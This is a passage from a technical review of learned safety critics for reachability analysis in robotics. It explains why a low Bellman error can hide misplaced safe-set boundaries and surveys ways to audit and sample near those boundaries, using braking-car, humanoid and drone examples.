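In the chain with the missing transition, the false values fit the data perfectly. At 9 m the recursion requires min{9, 1.5} = 1.5, and at 4.63 m it requires min{4.63, 1.5} = 1.5. No recorded transition starts at 1.5 m, so the recursion can't be checked there. The true values also fit the data, as does any other value at 1.5 m, provided the values at the earlier states are computed from it with the recursion.

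*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger et al., 2022) proves the general result for value functions that add up discounted rewards. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the value error is the difference between the estimated and true values. If the policy can reach a state-action pair that is missing from the data, some value function has zero Bellman error on every recorded transition but a value error of any chosen size. Discounting does not prevent this, because it guarantees a unique solution only if the Bellman equation holds at all relevant states, including those missing from the data.

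The Bellman error is hard to interpret even with complete data, because equal errors at a state and its successor mostly cancel, as in the earlier example of the car braking from 9.5 m. Wherever the margin does not cap the estimate, a uniform overestimate of 1 m produces a Bellman error of only 0.01 m at γ = 0.99 and 0.0001 m at γ = 0.9999. Raising γ therefore reduces the bias from discounting but makes such overestimates harder to detect.

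Fujimoto and colleagues found the same mismatch in standard simulated control tasks. Networks that minimized the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error but a higher value error than networks trained with the usual bootstrapped targets, even with a million transitions from the policy being evaluated. When the data came from another policy, some networks had almost no Bellman error but a large value error, even on the recorded states. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a safety critic's boundary is correct.

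### When new data correct the error

A crash that an optimistic filter fails to prevent gives the critic the data it lacked. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the equivalent process in ordinary Q-learning, where the agent tends to try an action whose value is too high, records the poor outcome and lowers the value at the next update. If a task policy drove at 10 m/s, the critic trained only up to 6 m/s would get its missing transitions this way.

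One crash may not be enough to correct the critic. *DisCor* (2020) calls the correction of value errors through newly collected data "corrective feedback", and argues that bootstrapping can prevent it, because updating a state's value does little good while the values of the states after it are still wrong. Old data also make the crash less likely to be sampled. If batches of 256 are drawn uniformly from a buffer of a million transitions, the transition that records the crash appears in about one batch in 3,900.

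A critic can't start correcting its error at a state until training visits that state. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this as the central difference between online and offline learning, because an offline agent never acts on its mistaken estimate and so never observes the consequence. A safeguard during training can have the same effect online. If a speed limiter holds the car at 6 m/s, the critic's error at 10 m/s remains no matter how long training runs, and it appears only when someone removes the limiter. A separate emergency brake that always stops the car early would also hide the error.

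Data from the fallback policy can also be too narrow. The bag-handling robot's safety policy, for example, may never grasp the bag. To broaden the data, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* adds the task policy's actions to the critic's training set. On a real robot arm, the share of trials that completed the task safely rose from 38% with a switching filter to 80% with the new filter. The new filter also used a smoothed margin function and made small corrections to each action instead of switching, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the broader data.

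### What longer targets repair

A critic can misjudge a state even though the data contain everything needed to value it correctly, because one-step updates are slow to carry the failure back. λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, addresses this delay. It looks at a random number n of recorded steps at once and uses the target

min{ ℓ(s_t), ℓ(s_{t+1}), …, ℓ(s_{t+n−1}), b }

where b is the critic's own estimate V(s_{t+n}) with probability δⁿ. Otherwise b drops out and only the recorded margins count. The probability that n equals k is (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), which makes the average length 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 at λ = 0.99. In practice the end of the recording and a maximum of 200 steps cut n short.

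When the car is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with ten records a second, the first record past the face of the wall comes 14 steps later. If the recording continues after impact, a single target has about an 87% chance of including that record at λ = 0.99, but less than a one in ten thousand chance at λ = 0.5.

The update is a contraction for any δ below 1, and its solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, so separate parameters control stability and accuracy. With δ and λ both at 0.99 and no limit on n, the contraction factor is about 0.50, so one exact round over all states roughly halves the error. At γ = 0.99, the one-step discounted equation takes about 69 rounds to do the same. For λ below 1, the solution can overestimate safety but never underestimate it, as with the discounted equation.

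Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 controlled joints in simulation and 29 in the hardware tests. They trained a walking policy and then learned its safety value, which is the smallest future margin under that policy rather than under the best possible control. The simulated tasks were walking on flat ground, walking over slopes and stairs with a height scan of the terrain, and avoiding thrown balls. The robot failed if it dropped too low, tilted more than 45 degrees or, in the third task, was hit. To get enough unsafe data, they disturbed the robot at the start of each episode. In the hardware tests, they pushed the robot or threw a ball at it.

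The baseline was one-step discounted learning with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. The table gives three scores, with λ-Reachability at λ = 0.99 first and the baseline second. The false-safe rate is the share of states leading to failure that the critic classified as safe. Early warning is the time between the critic's first alarm and the failure, as a share of the longest possible warning.

| Task | False-safe rate | Early warning | Mean squared value error |
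|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.21% / 49.31% | 99.98% / 22.05% | 0.09 / 1.04 |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.49% / 59.68% | 97.92% / 21.94% | 0.08 / 0.40 |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 6.12% / 60.47% | 99.40% / 22.61% | 0.13 / 0.18 |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.31% / 45.21% | 80.91% / 62.07% | 0.19 / 0.44 |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.54% / 72.20% | 73.59% / 13.52% | 0.48 / 0.75 |

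In the simulated ball task the value errors are close, yet the baseline missed ten times as many dangerous states.

The length of the target accounts for most of the improvement in simulation. On flat ground, the false-safe rate rose from 0.21% at λ = 0.99 to 0.38% at 0.95, 31.91% at 0.5 and 47.42% at 0. The last figure nearly matches the baseline's rate, as expected, because with λ = 0 and δ = 0.99 the average target equals the one-step discounted target at γ = 0.99. Lowering δ to 0.5 while keeping λ at 0.99 also raised the flat-ground rate, to 17.54%.

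The simulated comparison measures learning speed more than final accuracy. The critics trained for only 2,000 steps on batches of 256, while the data collection produced about two million records. Training therefore used each record about 0.25 times on average, which is very little for a method that moves information back one transition per update. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, and the discount may have caused some of the baseline's false-safe errors.

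The real-robot comparison shows the effect of longer targets less clearly, because λ-Reachability trained with extra loss terms that the baseline lacked, including one for getting the sign right. Even at λ = 0, its false-safe rate on flat ground was 31.80%, against the baseline's 45.21%, and longer targets can't explain that difference. The lowest rate on flat ground, 18.77%, came at λ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that long targets depend on the future being predictable, which it rarely is with noisy sensors.

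Longer multi-step targets are also harder to use when the critic must estimate a state's value under the best possible control. A car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a true value of +2 m, but if the recorded driver coasts into the wall, the multi-step target is negative. A critic trained on such targets would learn that the state is unsafe, even though the crash was avoidable. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating a fixed policy. They proposed using the same targets to train a safety-seeking policy but did not test this.

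Changing λ does not add states that are missing from the recordings. If the recording of the car stops at 1.5 m, every target for the earlier states is still either the smallest recorded margin or the critic's estimate at 1.5 m, and both can be positive. If no car ever exceeded 6 m/s, the critic still has to extrapolate to 10 m/s, even with longer targets.

The real-robot results point to the same limit. Chen and colleagues also trained a critic directly on the smallest margin in the rest of each recording, without bootstrapping. In simulation, this critic missed 0.09% of dangerous states on flat ground and 2.05% in the ball task. A version trained for the real robot, still on simulated data, missed 19.92% and 23.21%, respectively. Slow backward propagation of failure information cannot have caused those errors, since every training target already included any later failure in the recording.

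## How to find coverage gaps in a trained critic

A critic can have a low training loss and still misplace the safe-set boundary, so an auditor has to test the boundary directly. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, which are counting the training states near the boundary, comparing several critics there, and running the fallback policy from nearby states. A grid solution gives a stricter test when it is feasible to compute. Retraining the critic with one thing changed at a time then shows whether missing data caused the errors. These checks need measures that are sensitive to boundary errors, which barely affect the most common scores.

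### Why whole-volume scores mislead

Suppose a critic for the braking car places the boundary 0.5 m too close to the wall at every speed. Its IoU with the true safe set is high, at about 0.988, but it misclassifies 48% of the states within 0.5 m of the true boundary because it labels the whole unsafe half of that band as safe. This error led to the 2.2 m/s crash in the earlier example.

Intersection over union (IoU) can be higher for the more dangerous critic. A critic that places the boundary 0.5 m too far from the wall only makes the car brake early, but its IoU drops to 0.986. A critic that is exact up to 18 m/s but places the boundary 5 m too close to the wall above that speed has an IoU of 0.987, although it allows impacts at 7.1 m/s.

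False-safe rates are more informative, but different studies calculate them with different denominators. The critic with the 0.5 m error wrongly classifies 0.9% of all states as safe. These errors make up 1.2% of the states it classifies as safe and 3.5% of the unsafe states. Lee and colleagues divide by the states classified as safe, while Chen and colleagues, in their humanoid study, divide by the states that led to failure.

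Studies also differ in what they use as ground truth. Lee and colleagues sample a million starting states uniformly, run the learned controller from each and compare the critic's predictions with the outcomes. This tests whether the critic predicts its own controller's outcomes, and a critic can pass even if the controller fails from states where a better one would stay safe. For example, if a car's fallback policy always brakes at half power and the critic predicts that policy's outcomes perfectly, the critic's IoU is 1 against those outcomes but 0.72 against the true safe set.

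### Measuring the boundary itself

To score the boundary separately, Lee and colleagues take 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. In each slice they compare the curves where the learned value crosses zero with the curves of a reference solution, using three measures:

- **Boundary distance:** For every point on either set of curves, they find the distance to the nearest point on the other. They take the 95th percentile in each slice, so that a few stray points don't dominate, and average the ten worst slices.
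- **Mismatch:** The percentage of slices in which the predicted boundary has the wrong number of curves.
- **Missing:** The percentage of slices in which the network predicts no boundary at all.

The 40-variable publisher–subscriber system suits these measures because its true value can be computed without a 40-dimensional grid. The publisher's state decays at a known rate, and nothing else affects it. Once its path is known, each of the 39 subscribers is a separate one-variable problem, and the search is only over the arrival time. Because the task is to reach a target, a "false-safe" state here is one from which the network predicts success but its controller fails.

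MPC-DeepReach, one of the solvers compared, comes from *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025). It supplements DeepReach's usual training with value labels obtained by planning in simulation. The table shows each solver at the learning rate that gave it the highest IoU. The coordinates run from −1 to 1, so a boundary distance of 0.4 is a fifth of a slice's width.

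| Solver | IoU | False-safe | Boundary distance | Mismatch | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.983 | 0.25% | 0.424 | 72% | 9% |
| Park and Tu's solver | 0.968 | 2.53% | 0.553 | 62% | 0% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.350 | 27% | 0% |
| DeepReach | 0.927 | 6.60% | 0.566 | 58% | 0% |

MPC-DeepReach has the best IoU and false-safe rate, but it predicts the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of slices. On some of these, it puts the entire slice in one class. The slices take up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so these errors barely affect metrics computed from a million uniform samples. Selecting by IoU may have made the problem worse. The mismatch rate averaged 52% across all the learning rates tested, compared with 72% for the run with the highest IoU, although that run's boundary distance was better than average.

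The boundary measures are also limited, because they ignore the direction of an error. At low learning rates, Contract2Reach missed narrow strips of the reachable set, and the mismatch score counts this cautious mistake like any other. The slices also consist of unusual states, in which many subscribers share exactly the same value. A user who cares about typical states might reasonably prefer MPC-DeepReach, whose false-safe rate is a twelfth of Contract2Reach's. The comparison shows that neither kind of score can replace the other.

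### Count the training states

The first step in auditing the data is to evaluate the critic at every state in the replay buffer and group the states by predicted value, for example in steps of 0.5 m. The next is to split each group by region. If the braking car's data stop at 6 m/s, the groups near zero may look well filled overall because they contain thousands of states from slow cars. Splitting them by speed shows that they have no states from 6 to 20 m/s.

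Each region needs states on both sides of zero. States on the unsafe side are useful only if the buffer links them to a failure. In the earlier chain with the missing transition, the buffer contained a state 1.5 m from the wall and one inside the wall, so counting states would not have revealed the gap. The auditor should therefore trace recorded failures backwards and check that the transitions form an unbroken path through the band. It also helps to count episodes, since 16 consecutive records from one crash provide much less variety than records from 16 different crashes.

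A second measurement is the distance from the predicted boundary to the nearest training state. One can find points on that boundary by repeatedly bisecting the segment between two states with opposite predicted signs, as Lee and colleagues do when choosing training states. For the critic trained on speeds up to 6 m/s, the nearest training states are 4 m/s away from boundary points at 10 m/s and 14 m/s away from those at 20 m/s.

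Distances that combine metres with metres per second need a common scale, which can be based on how much each variable affects the critic's value. At 10 m/s, a change of 0.5 m/s affects the value about as much as a change of 1 m. All distances tend to be large in systems with many variables, so it helps to compare them with the typical distance between a held-out training state and its nearest neighbour.

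For a state–action critic, the count has to include actions, because missing actions can change which states the critic classifies as unsafe. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a safety critic inside a world model that has learned from camera images how a simulated car moves. When they removed all right turns from the world model's data, the critic classified states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

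This error is pessimistic, unlike most of those in the previous section, because the data lacked examples of escape rather than examples of failure. An auditor can therefore guess the direction of an error from what the data lacks. For a real robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random actions, 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets and 150 that did not, so their data contained both failures and ways to avoid them.

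### Compare several critics, but distrust agreement

Another easy check is to train several critics on the same data with different random seeds. If their values differ in sign at a point on the boundary, the data do not determine where the boundary is. Large disagreement is a good reason to collect more data there. Some designers also measure disagreement at run time to detect unfamiliar states.

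Agreement among critics is much weaker evidence, because critics trained on the same data have the same gaps and tend to fill them in the same way. Networks that extrapolate in nearly straight lines beyond 6 m/s may all make the same optimistic error at 10 m/s. The critics also share the bias from discounting, which adding more critics does not remove.

Lee and colleagues' results include an example of consistent error. On one publisher–subscriber slice, the true boundary has four curves, but MPC-DeepReach found only two of them at every learning rate tested. Those two were close to the reference, so even the boundary distance looked good. For their 13-variable quadrotor, the predicted boundaries almost coincided across learning rates, and the safe area of each slice changed by less than one percentage point. No reference solution exists for that system, so the paper presents this as evidence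 of consistency, not accuracy.

Starting some critics with high values and others with low values can make gaps easier to see in the comparison. In the chain with the missing transition, the data don't determine the value of the state at 1.5 m. If the critic is a table with one entry per state, that state's entry stays where it started, whether at +1.5 m or −10 m. Critics with enough data end up with the same value from either start. The contrast is less clear with neural networks, because training at other states also changes the output at 1.5 m.

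### Run the fallback policy from the band

The next check uses rollouts, which are simulated runs from chosen starting states. The auditor samples states from the predicted band, runs the fallback policy from each one in the simulator, and records the smallest margin. Each rollout must last long enough for a failure to happen, which takes up to 4 s for the braking car.

Reporting the results by band and region shows where the gap begins. The table gives the exact rates under full braking for a critic that is correct up to 6 m/s and extrapolates linearly above that speed.

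| Speed | False-safe share, predicted value 0 to 1 m | False-safe share, all states classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 m/s | 0% | 0% |
| 6–10 m/s | 47% | 1.2% |
| 10–15 m/s | 100% | 11% |
| 15–20 m/s | 100% | 41% |
| All speeds | 59% | 11% |

Between 6 and 10 m/s, the rate is 47% in the band just above the predicted boundary but only 1.2% over all accepted states, which is low enough that someone could dismiss it as noise.

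The number of rollouts depends on how small a failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. If 299 independently drawn states from one cell of such a table all stay safe, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the cell fails, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing 20 cells this way takes about 6,000 rollouts. With that many cells, some of the 1% limits may be wrong by chance, but using 597 rollouts per cell keeps the chance of even one wrong limit below 5%.

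### Use the failures to correct the threshold

Rollouts can correct a critic as well as test it. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, introduced a procedure that raises the filter's threshold until sampled failures disappear:

1. Draw N states uniformly from those whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round, draw from the whole state space.
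2. Run the fallback policy from each state.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and repeat with new states. If none fails, stop.

The number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

If the procedure stops with no failures, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the accepted states is unsafe. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 samples per round. Lowering β takes few extra samples because β appears only inside a logarithm, but cutting ε to a tenth takes ten times as many.

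The method was tested on a car that moves at 0.6 m/s, can only steer and must avoid a circle of radius 0.25 m. To produce a poor critic, DeepReach's training was stopped after 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000. The procedure took four rounds and raised the threshold to 0.3728, more than the obstacle's radius. In a check with a million new samples, about three per million accepted states failed, far below the permitted 1,000.

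The violations were concentrated near one heading, θ = π, but the threshold applied to every heading, so it removed safe states even where the network was almost accurate. To address this, Lin and Bansal trained a second network on a million random states to predict the outcome of each rollout. They sorted states into ten bins by its prediction and ran the procedure separately in each bin, which increased the recovered safe set by 35%. The guarantee holds even if the second network is inaccurate, because every bin has its own test, but a better predictor separates good regions from bad ones more cleanly.

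In the braking example, the critic trained on speeds up to 6 m/s makes its worst error at 20 m/s, where it overestimates by 19.6 m. A single threshold high enough to cover that error would classify a car parked 19 m from the wall as unsafe and keep only 59% of the true safe set. Separate thresholds for the four speed ranges in the table would keep 93%.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, then removed the requirement that the final sample contain no failures. If k of N rollouts fail, the permitted unsafe share ε must satisfy

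Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, and about 36,800 samples are enough for the earlier choice of ε and β. The paper also proves that split conformal prediction, a common way to bound a model's future errors from its errors on held-out data, leads to the same test.

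Tolerating failures greatly enlarges the accepted volume when a few outliers have forced the threshold up. For three cars avoiding one another, a system with nine variables, the accepted volume rose from 56% to 81% of the state space, but the guaranteed safe share of that volume fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

### What a limit on unsafe volume leaves open

These guarantees limit how much of the accepted set is unsafe, but not where the unsafe states lie. For the braking car, 0.1% of the safe set has the same volume as a strip about 4 cm wide along the entire boundary. A filter takes over at the predicted boundary, so if the errors form such a strip, every car that keeps driving until then hits the wall, though only at about 0.6 m/s. If the errors all lie at speeds above 19 m/s, the same volume makes a strip 73 cm wide, and the car hits the wall at 2.7 m/s.

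Leftover errors are probably near the threshold. The procedure keeps raising the threshold past the failures it finds, which removes those with lower learned values first. Any failures that remain have higher learned values than every failure found so far. If the critic's error varies smoothly, most of them will lie just above the new threshold, in the regions where the critic is worst.

An auditor can reduce this problem by applying the same test within a narrow band above the threshold. The states less than 0.5 m above the car's true boundary make up 1.4% of the safe set. For errors in that band, a limit of 0.1% on the unsafe share of the band is as strict as a limit of 0.0014% over the whole set. The test needs the same number of rollouts. Only the search for starting states takes longer, and evaluating the critic at random states takes little compute.

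The 2025 paper on MPC-DeepReach uses conformal prediction to raise the threshold in the same way, and its guarantee also concerns a share of the accepted states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets separate error limits for different regions and uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions that make those limits as tight as possible. The method deals with errors in perception networks, but the same algorithm could replace hand-picked regions in a critic's audit.

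Other methods aim to provide guarantees that don't depend on a random sample. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) certifies a learned set after training, either around the current state while the system runs or offline over a larger region, and demonstrates this on a racing drone with 12 state variables. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) turns a certified limit on the learning error into an inner and an outer estimate of the unsafe set. The true boundary lies between them, so where the gap is wide, the critic's error limit is too loose to locate the boundary. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* instead builds verification into training, after pre-training and adversarial training.

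### Compare with a grid solution

Rollouts cannot show whether failure was unavoidable from a given state or the fallback policy was weak, but a grid solution can for systems with up to about five variables. The grid must be finer than the errors of interest. Lin and Bansal used 101 points per variable for their steered car. The same number would put the braking car's grid points 0.5 m apart, which is too coarse to measure a boundary error of 0.5 m reliably. For larger systems, an auditor can sometimes test a simplified version with fewer variables, or exploit special structure as Lee and colleagues did.

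Nakamura and colleagues ran a grid comparison for a car with three state variables that drives at 1 m/s and must avoid a circular obstacle of radius 0.5 m. One critic received the true state and dynamics, while the other learned from images and the car's heading through the world model. The percentages are shares of all states. F1 is a combined accuracy score that counts false-safe and false-unsafe errors equally.

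| Result | Critic with true state | Critic from images |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, classified as safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe, classified as safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe, classified as unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe, classified as unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Safe starts that the fallback policy kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The critic with the true state has the higher F1 score, but it makes more than three times as many false-safe errors, accepting 5% of the truly unsafe states against 1.4% for the image-based critic. The last row shows that the image-based fallback policy failed from ten states that the grid had shown to be safe, so a test based only on rollouts would have wrongly counted those states as unsafe.

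These figures cover the whole volume, so an audit should also break the errors down by the grid's value and by region. Plotting the errors along the true boundary is particularly useful, because the predicted boundary may be so far off that the auditor has been sampling the wrong band.

### Separate coverage from other causes

A misplaced boundary does not by itself prove that data were missing. The discount, a weak fallback policy and a network that is too small can all produce false-safe states. An auditor can distinguish them by changing one thing at a time:

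| Possible cause | What to change or compare | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Compare the critic with the exact solution at its own γ | The two boundaries coincide |
| Weak fallback policy | Keep the critic and search for better actions from the failed states | The search finds a safe trajectory |
| Limited network capacity | Train the same network directly on correct values | The errors remain |
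| Poor coverage | Add transitions from the suspect region and keep the number of updates fixed | The errors shrink there, but not when the extra data come from elsewhere |

Several causes can contribute to the same boundary error. Suppose the braking car's critic has γ = 0.99 and crosses zero at 8 m when the speed is 10 m/s. The true boundary is at 10 m, and the exact discounted solution crosses at 9.31 m. The discount accounts for 0.69 m of the 2 m error, and other causes account for the remaining 1.31 m.

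In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps separate errors in the critic's value from weaknesses in the fallback policy. They trained a safety critic and a fallback policy for a simulated wheeled robot, then compared two filters. One intervened when the critic's value fell to a threshold. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot reached a safe stop within 100 steps.

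The simulation-based filter had no safety violations in either of two tasks across five random seeds. The value-based filter had some, even though the researchers tried several thresholds and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. The fallback policy could evidently keep the robot safe when the filter switched to it in time, which suggests that the critic's values were the main problem. This doesn't show that poor coverage caused the errors, because the discount (γ = 0.995) may have contributed.

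An auditor needs correct training labels to test whether a network has enough capacity. Lin and Bansal (2023) came close to this test when they retrained the value network on the outcomes of its own policy's rollouts, using a loss that gave cautious errors a thousandth of the weight of optimistic ones. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network yielded no safe set at the required level of 99.99%. After retraining, the accepted set covered 19% of the state space, so network size alone can't explain the original failure.

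The same paper reports a gap at the edge of the training region. In a rocket-landing problem without no-go zones, retraining increased the accepted volume by 9.6%, mostly in one corner of the state space. Trajectories from that corner left the solver's training region, although the policy still landed the rocket. Auditors can find this kind of gap by recording where rollouts go as well as whether they fail.

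Comparing two networks can easily leave the cause of their different errors unclear, as in Lin and Bansal's 2022 experiments. Their well-trained steered-car network needed a threshold of only −0.0016, so it was slightly cautious. But it differed from the poor network in two ways, because it trained for longer and its training accounted for headings repeating after a full turn. The poor network's errors were concentrated at θ = π, where the heading value wraps to −π. Either change could have removed these errors. A shortage of training points there is an unlikely cause because DeepReach samples uniformly.

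Adding transitions from a suspect region to the replay buffer also makes the algorithm train on that region more often. If the errors shrink, the new data may have supplied missing information, or the critic may have needed more updates there. To distinguish these explanations, one can repeat the run with only the old data, sampling that region as often as in the run with added data. Each version should run with several seeds because training runs can differ by chance.

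## Sampling around the critic's current boundary

A simulator that can start from any state can generate training data near the boundary without needing a trajectory to reach it. The true boundary is unknown during training, so the usual methods sample around the zero crossing of the critic's current estimate and move the samples as the estimate changes. This puts data where errors matter most, but the critic's mistakes also affect which states it trains on.

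### Rejection sampling

The simplest method is to draw states uniformly, evaluate the critic at each one and keep those whose predicted value is within a chosen distance of zero. The simulator then runs only from the kept states. If the braking car's critic is roughly right, about 1.9% of draws have predicted values within 0.5 m of zero, so finding each kept state takes about 53 network evaluations. That is usually little computation compared with simulating an episode.

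The number of draws that rejection sampling needs can rise steeply with the number of variables. Suppose the unsafe set is a ball of radius 0.5 inside a cube that runs from −1 to 1 in every variable, and the designer wants states within 0.05 of the ball's surface. About one uniform draw in 13 lands in this band with two variables, compared with about one in 183,000 with ten. The ball is a hard case because every variable affects the distance to it. If the boundary depends on only a few variables, the band's share of the volume need not shrink as others are added, and rejection sampling can remain practical.

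Sampling from a narrow band takes many draws even in low dimensions. For the car, finding one state with a predicted value within 1 cm of zero takes about 2,500 draws.

### Bisection sampling

Contract2Reach, the solver of Lee and colleagues, replaces this random search with bisection. The solver uses known dynamics and divides the time horizon into slices 0.02 s apart. It trains a separate set of network weights for each slice, working backwards from the end. In the last slice no time remains, so the value equals the margin. Every earlier slice has to satisfy

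V(s, t) = min{ ℓ(s), (1 − β) V(s, t + 0.02) + β · max over controls of V(s′, t) }

where s′ is the state 0.005 s after s. The value at t + 0.02 comes from the slice trained just before, which stays fixed. The weight β is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8, and the update is a contraction with that factor, so it needs no discount. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution approaches the true value as both time steps shrink.

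The slices also give the sampler a boundary to start from. In the last slice, the boundary is the constraint edge, which the designer already knows, and it moves only a little between slices. For the braking car, it would move at most 0.4 m, the distance the car covers in 0.02 s at 20 m/s. Other solvers, such as the one by Dallas and colleagues, sample along whole trajectories instead.

The sampler maintains a pool of starting states, which it rebuilds as follows:

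1. Take the states that recent rollouts visited and split them by the sign of their predicted value. The prediction comes from a slowly updated copy of the network.
2. Join a positive state to a negative one with a straight segment.
3. Evaluate the network at the midpoint and keep the half whose ends have opposite signs.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is short enough, and add the resulting point to the pool.
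5. Rebuild the pool every 500 training iterations, because the predicted boundary moves as the network learns. Each slice trains for 30,000 iterations, so this happens about 60 times per slice.

Boundary points make up 60% of the pool, and other visited states make up the rest. Each round of data collection takes 70% of its starting states from the pool and draws 30% uniformly from the whole domain. The starting states are therefore 42% boundary points, 28% other visited states and 30% uniform samples. The visited states matter because the training targets depend on values there, and the uniform samples keep the network accurate away from the boundary.

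For example, a critic for the braking car might output d − 0.08v². At 10 m/s, it crosses zero 8 m from the wall instead of 10 m. The segment runs from the state (20 m, 6 m/s), where the prediction is positive, to (4 m, 14 m/s), where it is negative.

| Halving | Midpoint | Critic's value | True value | Midpoint replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m, 10 m/s | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | positive end |
| 2 | 8 m, 12 m/s | −3.5 m | −6.4 m | negative end |
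| 3 | 10 m, 11 m/s | 0.3 m | −2.1 m | positive end |
| 4 | 9 m, 11.5 m/s | −1.6 m | −4.2 m | negative end |
| 5 | 9.5 m, 11.25 m/s | −0.6 m | −3.2 m | negative end |
| 6 | 9.75 m, 11.13 m/s | −0.2 m | −2.6 m | negative end |

Bisection brings the critic's value within 1 cm of zero in twelve halvings, whereas rejection sampling takes about 2,500 draws. The number of halvings barely depends on dimension. The diagonal of a 40-variable cube is about 4.5 times as long as that of a square with the same side, which adds only two or three halvings.

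The last state in the table is close to the critic's boundary but well inside the unsafe set. A car that brakes fully from there hits the wall at about 5.1 m/s. If a rollout records that crash and training lowers the value there, the next rebuild of the pool finds a crossing farther from the wall. Repeating this can move the predicted boundary to the true one, but only if there is already a predicted boundary nearby.

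### Where bisection falls short

Boundary points can be easy to generate and still cover the boundary poorly. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the pool holds about 39,000 boundary points. The boundary of a 13-variable set has 12 dimensions, and a regular lattice of 39,000 points would have fewer than three along each. Combining the points from all the rebuilds for one slice would raise that to between three and four. Even with targeted sampling, the number of points needed to cover the boundary grows with dimension, as Liu and colleagues found for forward reachable sets.

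The points also depend on which states the rollouts visited. Bisection alone would not give the critic trained up to 6 m/s any faster states, because a straight segment between two states at or below 6 m/s never exceeds that speed. If only a few visited states have negative predictions, every segment ends at one of them, and the crossings may cluster. Pairing states separately within each speed range would spread the crossings out.

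Plain averaging doesn't give the correct midpoint for some variables. The midpoint between headings of 179° and −179° should be 180°, but averaging gives 0°. The average of two unit quaternions, which represent a robot's orientation, generally has to be rescaled to unit length.

Bisection works well when each query returns the true label and the boundary is smooth. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, tested it on two-dimensional maps of the best action in each state. With a limit of 100 queries, the map reconstructed by bisection was wrong for 2.5% of states, compared with 27% for uniform queries. With a limit of 10,000, the error rates were 0.03% and 1.1%. The method relied on smooth, ordered boundaries, and on maps made of scattered fragments it got 18.6% of states wrong even with about 22,000 queries.

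### Unsafe regions with no predicted boundary

Bisection needs a pair of states with opposite predicted signs. If the critic gives positive values throughout an unsafe region and its surroundings, bisection finds no zero crossing there. Rejection also misses the region unless the wrong values happen to be close to zero.

Suppose a speed bump 40 m from the wall wrecks any car that crosses it faster than 18 m/s. A car at 20 m/s needs 7.6 m to slow down enough, so at 45 m from the wall, only 5 m before the bump, it can no longer avoid being wrecked. A critic trained only on the wall outputs +5 m for that state. The states that the bump makes unsafe fill about 0.75% of the domain, but the boundary sampler misses them because the predicted sign never changes there, and it keeps refining the boundary near the wall.

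It is the uniform samples that can find such a region. Lee and colleagues use 65,536 starting states per round for their larger systems. At that number, about 19,700 are drawn uniformly, and about 147 of those land in the bump's unsafe region. Once crashes from those states have pushed some predictions below zero, bisection can find the new zero crossing and add samples around it.

This safeguard weakens as the dangerous region gets smaller. If the bump is harmful only when three other variables each lie in a particular tenth of their range, the expected number of useful starts falls from 147 to 0.15, and most rounds contain none. Contract2Reach's buffer holds only the latest four rounds, so it may soon drop the few crashes that occur. The expected number of useful starts grows in proportion to the share of starts sampled uniformly, so even an entirely uniform sampler would get only about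 one useful start every two rounds.

The sampler can also find the region by choosing states where an ensemble of critics disagrees, even if every prediction is positive. This fails where all the critics make the same error, as it does in an audit. Contract2Reach has an ensemble of two networks, but Lee and colleagues do not describe using the two networks' disagreement to choose states.

A sampler can also search for violations of the reachability equation instead of sign changes. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* does this with known dynamics. Its training requires that the value not fall under the best available control wherever the network predicts safety. Each search scans 4,096 random configurations of obstacles and time horizon, adjusts them to make violations worse, and stores the 64 worst for training.

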